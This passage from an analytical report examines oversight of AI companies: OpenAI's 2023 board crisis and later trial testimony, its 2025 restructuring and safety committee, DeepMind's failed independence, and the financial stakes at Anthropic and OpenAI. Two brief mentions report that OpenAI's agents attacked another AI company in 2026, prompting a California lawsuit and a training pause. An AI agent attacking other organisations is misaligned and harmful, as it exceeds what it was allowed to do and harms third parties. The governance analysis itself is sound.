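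Suppose, for illustration, that overseers want to stop a release and value the harm they would prevent at 10. If the staff walked out in protest, the damage to the organisation's mission would be 30. When p is the probability of a walkout, stopping the release makes sense only if 10 is greater than 30p, so p must be below one third. Overseers who put the probability at 40% will approve the release. Nobody needs to threaten them, and outsiders will see only an approval. (Anthropic's trustees are in a similar position, because founders and employees could join forces to dissolve their trust.)

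### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, chose its own members and answered to no shareholders. Investors had accepted documents that advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI. They were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders. Sutskever and the outsiders together had the four votes needed for a majority.

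On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was dismissing him. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. It made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

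On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or any problem with finances or safety. This gave employees even less reason to accept the decision. Investors pressed for Altman's return.

Altman went back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight in San Francisco, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

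On Monday employees published a letter threatening to join that group unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. By the evening more than 700 of about 770 had signed. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for them all. They also alleged that the directors had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever signed too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

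On Tuesday Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs at Microsoft with matching pay. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The old directors won some concessions, as neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

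The employees also had money at stake. They had been about to sell shares in a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. If the company had collapsed, they would have lost the sale. Employees therefore had reason to sign the letter whether they thought Altman's return was best for the mission or only wanted to be paid.

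| Who could object | What they could do | What it would have cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Leave together for Microsoft | Little in pay, though they would probably have lost the share sale |
| Microsoft | Hire the staff, or hold back money and computing power | Damage to its investment, partly offset by gaining the staff |
| Buyers of employees' shares | Withdraw the offer | Very little |
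| Other investors | Sue the directors | Legal fees, with poor prospects given what they had accepted |

The directors had the power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company running without him. Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit, but the employees' threat to leave mattered far more. Microsoft made that threat credible, because 700 people can leave in a week much more easily if one employer will hire them all. Microsoft could also have put pressure on the company directly. The news site Semafor reported that Microsoft had transferred only a fraction of the money it had promised and that much of its commitment was cloud computing.

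### What later investigation and testimony have added

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or warning important partners, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Altman then rejoined the board.

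The summary cleared Altman of the worst suspicions, but it came from a company he was running again, and outsiders cannot check it against the evidence. Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and later started xAI, brought a lawsuit in 2024 that made more of that evidence public. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors before the dismissal, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Much of his material came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the people involved. He also testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic over the weekend, but no merger followed.

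These are one witness's allegations, but they show that the directors had much more information than they gave the public in their single vague sentence, even if some of it was secondhand.

The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. In a video deposition, Toner called the mission of benefiting humanity "deeply related" to safety, Courthouse News reports. The witnesses that day included a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on non-profit governance, and each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman rejected the charge that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity" and testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). When Musk's lawyer put it to him that business associates had called him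 deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, but he got none of these. On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit origins. The verdict is therefore not evidence that OpenAI kept or broke its founding commitments. Musk also had a rival company to promote, as OpenAI's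 lawyers stressed. He said he would appeal.

### Rival explanations of the board's defeat

Toner and McCauley think the governance itself failed. In *The Economist* in May 2024, they wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for government regulation. Their view fits the table above. The board had complete legal control, but everyone it needed to run the company stood to lose money from its decision. A more skilful board would have faced the same share sale and the same dependence on Microsoft.

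Another explanation is that the directors had a sound power and used it badly. WilmerHale's findings about haste support this, and so does Sutskever's testimony, since the directors had a long memo but chose to publish one sentence. Even Shear, the chief executive they had just appointed, reportedly threatened to leave unless they showed him evidence for the dismissal. The directors could have briefed Microsoft in advance, secured Murati's support and given staff specific examples. They had a reason for secrecy, because Altman would have had time to organise if he had known, but it also left them without allies when the conflict began.

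A third view is that the employees were a legitimate check on four board members who answered to nobody. The staff knew the company well and had good reason to object when the board tried to remove its leader without explanation. This defence is weaker because the employees were about to sell their shares and because OpenAI's exit agreements limited what people who left could say. The employees also had no duty to the public, which the non-profit existed to serve.

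These explanations can all be partly true. A careful board might have won, but a safeguard that works only when directors prepare perfectly is weak, and outsiders should not count on it when a decision has to be made in days. The employees' letter showed how much power each side had, but neither the letter nor the outcome shows whether Altman deserved to lose his job.

### How DeepMind failed to gain independence

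DeepMind's leaders lost a similar contest before they had any formal power. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the founders had held talks with Google to seek a legal structure like that of a non-profit, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks had ended.

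DeepMind was in a weak position to insist because it depended on Alphabet's money and Google's computers. It lost about £477 million in 2019, the year Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Its researchers could have left, but they would have needed another backer as rich as Google, and that backer would probably have wanted control too. In response to the report, DeepMind said it had explored various structures within Alphabet over the years and had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

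Google's refusal is only modest evidence against its trustworthiness. An owner with no interest in safety would have refused to give up an expensive laboratory, but so would most responsible owners. It is stronger evidence that DeepMind has autonomy only as long as Alphabet allows it.

### The 2025 restructuring of OpenAI

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed that its for-profit arm run the business while the non-profit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that this would have ended the non-profit's oversight. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta,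 objected. OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025 and completed a revised version that October. The table draws on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics.

| | From 2019 to 2025 | First plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove directors, and approves safety decisions |
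| Mission against profit | Mission came first | Balanced at best | Only the mission counts on safety and security |
| Non-profit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Attorneys general | Oversaw the whole through the non-profit | Almost no oversight of the business | Oversee the Foundation and its agreed conditions |

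Special Class N shares give the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, the right to appoint the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out the terms. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote for directors, so managers cannot dilute the Foundation's power by issuing stock without its consent.

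On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance the two. It also weakens the threat of an investor lawsuit over a delayed release, because the investor would have to argue that directors should have considered interests the charter forbids them to consider.

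The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board meetings and receives the information given to directors. This access gives the committee a better chance than most overseers of hearing about a dangerous model in time.

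The attorneys general can also defend the arrangement. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Members of the public cannot enforce the Foundation's duties themselves, but under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California has shown it is willing to sue. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the state sued both the Foundation and the company over an attack by OpenAI's agents on another AI company.

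### Gaps in the Foundation's control

Shareholders can also remove directors, with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the company and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), Microsoft held 27%. If votes followed those stakes, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have taken about 90% of all the other shares, including Microsoft's. Later share sales have changed the numbers. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so investors can put pressure on a director but cannot install their own candidate.

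The two boards also consist largely of the same people. As *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, counts them, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, who joined in September 2026. His arrival satisfied a condition that at least two directors serve only the Foundation within a year, with about six weeks to spare. (California's wording calls for "at least one current" director besides Kolter, which could have meant that someone already on both boards should give up a seat. The critics accept the appointment as enough.)

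Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The training may help a director who is confused about those duties, but it would be less helpful to one who has just approved a launch at the company and must now vote at the Foundation to stop it. The same directors could also give up the Class N shares, because the memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board.

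The Foundation also has a reason to want fast growth, because its warrant entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the committee toward speed. Even so, the coalition judged the final terms a substantial improvement on the first plan. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Bonta said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensure OpenAI will use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety.

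### Whether the safety committee has used its power

The committee has become more independent since it began. When OpenAI set it up, Altman was one of its four members and it could only make recommendations to the board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and the committee became an oversight body under Kolter. OpenAI said then that the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for its model o1.

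There is no confirmed case of the committee stopping a release against management's wishes, although there were several occasions for it in 2026. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July attack and delayed its model Astra, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents these as the company's own decisions and does not mention the committee. In September OpenAI also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The explanation came from the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026).

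The committee may have pressed for these delays in private, or managers may have acted first because they expected it to refuse. Managers may equally have been responding to bad publicity and regulators while the committee did very little. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which happened by publishing what the committee reviewed, what it asked for and whether managers agreed. Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but his own committee does not yet provide much of either.

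The power to halt one release should be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. A delay of a few weeks is less likely to make 700 people resign, and the directors can use this power without risking the whole company. OpenAI also now buys computing power from several suppliers, so Microsoft has less leverage over it. But a long delay to a flagship model would cost employees and investors a lot of money, and the Foundation is not known to have imposed one.

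### Evidence from companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled large businesses for generations, especially in Denmark, where examples include the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, carried less debt and survived longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite the group's finding that about 60% of foundation-owned companies reach the age of 40, against about 10% of others.

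Part of this gap may come from selection, since the companies that founders leave to foundations tend to be doing well already. Danish law also makes it hard for foundations to give up their purpose, and a public authority supervises them. The research does show that a company can survive even if its controlling owner's main aim is not profit. In an earlier study of listed Danish companies, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that those under foundation control performed no worse financially than the rest.

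But a foundation could keep a company for a century by never opposing its managers, so lasting that long wouldn't show that it could restrain them. OpenAI's Foundation might one day have to sacrifice much of the company's value to do so. Novo Nordisk is a rare public example of a foundation winning a conflict. In October 2025 its foundation, which has about 77% of the votes, demanded faster changes to the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other independent directors stepped down, shareholders elected the foundation's own chair to lead the company's board in November, and the business carried on. The foundation had voting control, and no rival was offering to hire all the company's scientists over a weekend. It also wanted to improve the company's commercial performance, so investors had less reason to resist than if it had wanted to stop a profitable product.

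Research comparing the foundations with one another is more directly relevant to OpenAI. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation's board was from the company's management, including whether the same people served on both sides. Companies performed better when the separation was greater. The study found a correlation over six years, and it measured economic performance, not loyalty to a mission. Still, it suggests that foundations supervise companies better when their boards are more separate from management, and OpenAI's Foundation shares nine of its eleven directors with the company it supervises.

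## Following the money and the conflicts of interest

Separating the Foundation's board from the company's would remove only one kind of conflict. A director who sits on a single board can still gain from a launch through shares, a supply contract or a private investment. Employees can gain too. OpenAI's staff had a share sale to protect when they forced Altman's return in 2023. An outsider can list these interests person by person to judge how far they might sway a decision.

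### How to map the incentives behind a decision

1. Pick one decision and its options, such as releasing a model now, delaying it by two months for more tests, or cancelling it.
2. List the people who decide, the people who can block the decision and the people who supply the information for it. A researcher who writes up an ambiguous safety test belongs on the list even without a vote.
3. Write beside each name what that person gains or loses under each option, including pay, shares, promotion, contracts and outside investments. The difference between the options matters more than the person's total wealth.
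4. Add the dates. Money that arrives in March is a stronger reason to hurry than shares that nobody can sell for years, particularly if any harm from the model would take longer to appear.
5. Where someone has a private stake, find out who must approve the decision in that person's place, and whether the substitute depends on that person for a job.

### A worked example from Anthropic's listing

After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, NPR reported that each of the seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion and that the 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If Anthropic delayed a model for two months and its shares fell by 5%, each co-founder's stake would lose more than $1 billion in value and the average employee's about $2.2 million. The 5% is only illustrative, because nobody knows how the market would react.

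| Who | Holding | Paper loss from a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founder | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Co-founder, counting only the fifth not pledged to charity | $4 billion | $200 million |
| Employee with the average holding | $44 million | $2.2 million |
| Employee with $10 million | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None |

The founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days after the listing, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. If a delay in January lowered the share price and the price recovered by the following November, the founders would lose no cash, but an employee who had planned to sell in the spring would. The founders have far larger sums at stake, but employees have more reason to care about the price in a particular month.

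Delaware law does not make anyone step aside from approval decisions merely for owning the company's shares. Such a rule would be hard to apply at Anthropic, because almost everyone there who could interpret a worrying test result owns shares. This is a good argument for giving a say to people without a stake, as Anthropic does with its trustees.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported nine days after the listing that the company's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion to closer to $1 trillion. A fall of that size costs a founder several times the $1 billion in the example, and this one was not caused by a delayed model. A founder who can tolerate such swings may not be very sensitive to a 5% fall.

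### What the average of $44 million hides

Few employees hold close to the average amount. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each, as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million and about 5,100 hold more than $1 million, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. If these estimates are right, the median employee probably holds little more than $10 million, about a quarter of the average, and the top 600 together hold at least $60 billion.

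The research firm Sacra's estimate is much lower, at roughly 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million. Part of the gap arises because Sacra counts only vested equity, which people have already earned by staying long enough. Both estimates come from models because Anthropic's filing does not give individual holdings.

The filing shows that employees' stock options carried $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion depended on employees staying, which gave them a reason not to resign over a decision they disliked.

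The effect of a fall in the share price also depends on the price at which an option lets its holder buy. Options that Anthropic granted up to 2023 let their holders buy shares at an average of 52 cents, so at the offer price of $83 they would lose almost the same percentage of their value as shares. If a recent junior recruit had options to buy at $70, a 5% fall would cut the gain on each from $13 to $8.85, or by about a third. The recruit may therefore mind a delay that lowers the price more than a colleague who is a hundred times richer.

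### Whether the charitable pledges bind

Anthropic's founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, which cites Fortune. Neither the dates nor the recipients are settled, and a founder who broke the promise would suffer only reputational damage.

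The founders could also give away most of their shares without losing control. World Journal reports that each founder stays in Founder LLC, and keeps a say over the majority of votes, as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing.

Even a founder who keeps the pledge may care about the whole $1 billion. The table's figure of $200 million is right only if the founder doesn't care how much charities receive. Someone who believes that donations save lives could mind charities losing $800 million more than losing $200 million personally. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive for hurrying, but the founder may still hurry in order to give more, and a sincere person would find that motive easier to defend.

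Anthropic's matching scheme for staff strengthens this effect. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, matched three to one by the company, while later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, matched one to one. Suppose an early employee with $10 million in vested shares pledges half. If the company matches in shares, charities get $20 million and the employee keeps $5 million. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost the employee and the charities a combined $1.25 million, compared with $500,000 for the employee alone if there had been no pledge.

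Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so unlike a charitable foundation, it need not pay out a minimum each year or publish its tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that charities tend to shift their programmes "toward where the money is". Many of Anthropic's founders and staff favour AI safety as a cause, so safety groups that hope for their donations also stand to benefit if Anthropic's share price rises.

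### When staff can sell their shares

When a company lets staff sell shares at set times, they benefit from a high share price on those dates. Anthropic's listing was one such date. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that, by Forbes' estimates, Dario Amodei's net worth rose from just over $14 billion before the listing to $22.7 billion on the first afternoon of trading.

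Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company's first results. After that, most must set the number, price and date of their sales in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The waiting period stops employees from selling as soon as they see a bad test result, but those with a sale already scheduled can still hope that any bad news comes out after it.

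Private companies also let staff sell shares. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of the $10.3 billion in shares that the company had authorised for sale, according to hirado.hu's *A ChatGPT-t fejlesztő OpenAI lett a világ legértékesebb magánvállalata* (2025). Analysts took the shortfall as a sign of confidence in the company, but it also means that staff chose to keep more of their wealth tied to OpenAI's success. Anthropic's buyback earlier that year let people with two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

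Cash can also make people more independent. A researcher with $2 million in the bank can resign over a reckless launch much more easily than one whose savings all depend on the next funding round. Dario Amodei makes a similar argument about Anthropic as a whole. According to NPR, he said that the listing had put the company in a stronger financial position and so "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". He has a point, since the company raised about $107 billion, so a late model would not now threaten its survival. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, expects the opposite. He told NPR that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company.

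### Investors who also sell chips and computing power

A venture capital fund gains from an AI company when its shares rise, but a supplier that invests also gains from every order. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. At an assumed profit margin of 20%, Microsoft would earn $6 billion on those sales, more than its full investment, even if the shares became worthless. Such an investor gains if the company trains and runs large models, whether or not the company itself prospers.

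Google and Amazon are in the same position on a larger scale. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at roughly 14% of Anthropic, with a contractual limit of 15%, and estimated Amazon's in the mid-to-high teens. Each stake was then worth at least about $135 billion. Their shares carry almost no votes. No venture capital firm owns more than 2%, according to Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, and one of its sources said Anthropic wanted to keep any single investor from gaining outsized control. But a supplier can influence a company without votes if the company cannot easily replace the supplier's chips or data centres.

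OpenAI depends on its investors in a similar way. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile article, relays The Information's account of a confidential draft of OpenAI's prospectus. By that account, 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, a category that includes investors such as Microsoft, and OpenAI has committed to buying $665 billion of chips, energy and data centres. If these figures are right, the commitments may put more pressure on OpenAI than any investor does, because it would still owe the money if it delayed a model for more tests.

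Some financial interests reduce the pressure to release models quickly. Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gains less from one beating the other to a release than an investor in only one of them would. Suppliers would also lose orders if an accident led governments to restrict large models.

### Advertising and business customers

A company that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer with its product, while one that sells to businesses has to keep their trust. Gadinis (2026) uses this difference to contrast xAI with Anthropic. He writes that xAI relies heavily on advertisements within conversations and that "a less constrained chatbot is a more engaging one". SpaceX, xAI's owner, told investors that the chatbot Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes were "intended to provide users with greater flexibility and control". Anthropic has promised to keep Claude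 free of advertising, and its biggest customers include banks, insurers and drugmakers.

Gadinis gives an opinion and no measurements of how either model affects safety. Meta's history gives his argument some support. According to a syndicated column on NDTV, Meta came under pressure for quarterly growth after it listed in 2012, and changed its news feed in a way that amplified divisive posts. The company said at the time that it was showing more high-quality content.

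Selling to businesses gives an AI company the most incentive to fix faults that those businesses would notice. A bank will drop a model that leaks account details or invents figures. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop someone else from using the model to design a pathogen, and it might switch to a rival whose safeguards get in the way less often. Business revenue is therefore fairly good evidence that a company will work on reliability and data security, but weak evidence that it will protect people who aren't its customers.

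Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. This gives them an interest in holding people's attention, but also lets them delay releasing a model without losing their main income. OpenAI sells to both consumers and businesses, so its incentives vary from product to product.

### Altman's investments in companies that deal with OpenAI

Sam Altman may stand to gain from a hurried launch through his large stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, although he has no direct equity in OpenAI itself and his salary was $66,000 in 2024. In May 2026 Elon Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of nine such companies, in which Altman's holdings came to more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. The largest stake was $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant.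 He also held $633 million in Stripe, a payments company, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, an anti-ageing company.

The size of an OpenAI contract is a poor guide to the size of Altman's conflict of interest. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the chipmaker Cerebras, but Altman's stake there was worth only $3.2 million, according to the same report. His financial interest in Helion is far larger.

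Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint as *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*. Investors had previously valued Helion at $5.4 billion. If the $1.7 billion figure for his stake in the court document was based on that earlier valuation, the new valuation would have raised the stake's paper value to about $11 billion. Some OpenAI employees doubted the technology, and some stayed out of an internal chat about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

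OpenAI refused to invest in Helion, but it signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion has cited the contract in talks with investors, so Altman could benefit from OpenAI's name even though OpenAI did not invest.

Altman replied under oath that he had followed normal rules. He said he did not sign an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Helion in 2024 and had been "recused from it on both sides". To recuse oneself is to take no part in a decision because of a private interest. He said that other people were in the room during talks with Reddit, in which he also had shares, and that the board would approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". He left Helion's board in March 2026, as the two companies explored a larger deal.

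He also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for it. He recused himself from the final decision, but he had already suggested the idea, and the staff who assessed the later proposal knew that their chief executive wanted it. After his reinstatement in 2023, OpenAI's new board assigned an audit committee to review conflicts and strengthened its policy on them, but it has not published the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he may propose such deals, who reviews them or how often they are rejected.

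OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion counts in its favour, since a company that Altman could use as he pleased would probably have invested. Allegations of self-dealing remain unproven. Ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the matter, and a House committee asked Altman for information, but neither request was a finding of wrongdoing. Musk's lawsuit failed because he brought it too late.

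These holdings bear mainly on whether Altman puts OpenAI's interests ahead of his own. They are also somewhat relevant to safety, because companies that sell electricity and chips gain when OpenAI grows faster. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that the company's pace must depend on safety, not business pressure. In the same month he said that OpenAI had delayed its plans to go public. A company gives up more by delaying a listing than by making such a statement, though a falling market can also make it wait.

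Zuckerberg and Musk have most of their wealth in companies they run, and public filings disclose much of it. Their financial interests are easier for outsiders to see than Altman's, but no smaller.

### How much conflicts of interest affect judgement elsewhere

AI companies have made too few comparable decisions for anyone to measure how money affects them, but medicine and finance have longer records. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers to compare drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that an outcome was 27% more common in sponsored studies.

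| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. The result on harms, which are the closest parallel to a dangerous AI model, is too uncertain to support any conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low. Companies may also sponsor trials of products they already expect to succeed, which would explain part of the gap without any bias in the research.

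Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks miss the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways sponsors can influence a study, such as choosing the question, reporting selectively and putting "spin" in the conclusions. An AI company that tests its own model has the same opportunities. Even if each test looks sound, someone reading the company's safety report should ask which tests it left out and whether its conclusion follows from its results.

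Credit ratings provide a cleaner comparison, because two agencies often rate the same bond. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P was stricter than Moody's until it also began charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose by about 20% of a category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. They rose only where issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

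Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, studied credit rating agencies in India, which must disclose what issuers pay them for other services such as consulting. An agency with such income from an issuer rated it 0.3 notches higher than other agencies did, a notch being the smallest step on the rating scale. Companies that bought these services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, which suggests that the higher ratings were too generous and didn't just reflect better knowledge of the client.

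The evidence on whether issuer payment makes credit ratings less reliable is mixed. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* found that optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later, perhaps because closer ties gave the agencies better information. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with one investor-paid agency and found that neither arrangement was stricter or more accurate overall. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants gave higher ratings when an important investor client would profit from a rise and lower ones when the client would profit from a fall. Having investors pay therefore changed the direction of the bias, though the effect was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

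In these studies, money shifts judgements modestly on average, and the effect is largest when the payer has the most to gain. If AI companies are similar, their financial interests will rarely lead anyone to call an obviously dangerous model safe, but they could decide a borderline case. Many safety decisions are borderline, and a small bias repeated over dozens of releases adds up.

### From financial pressure to behaviour

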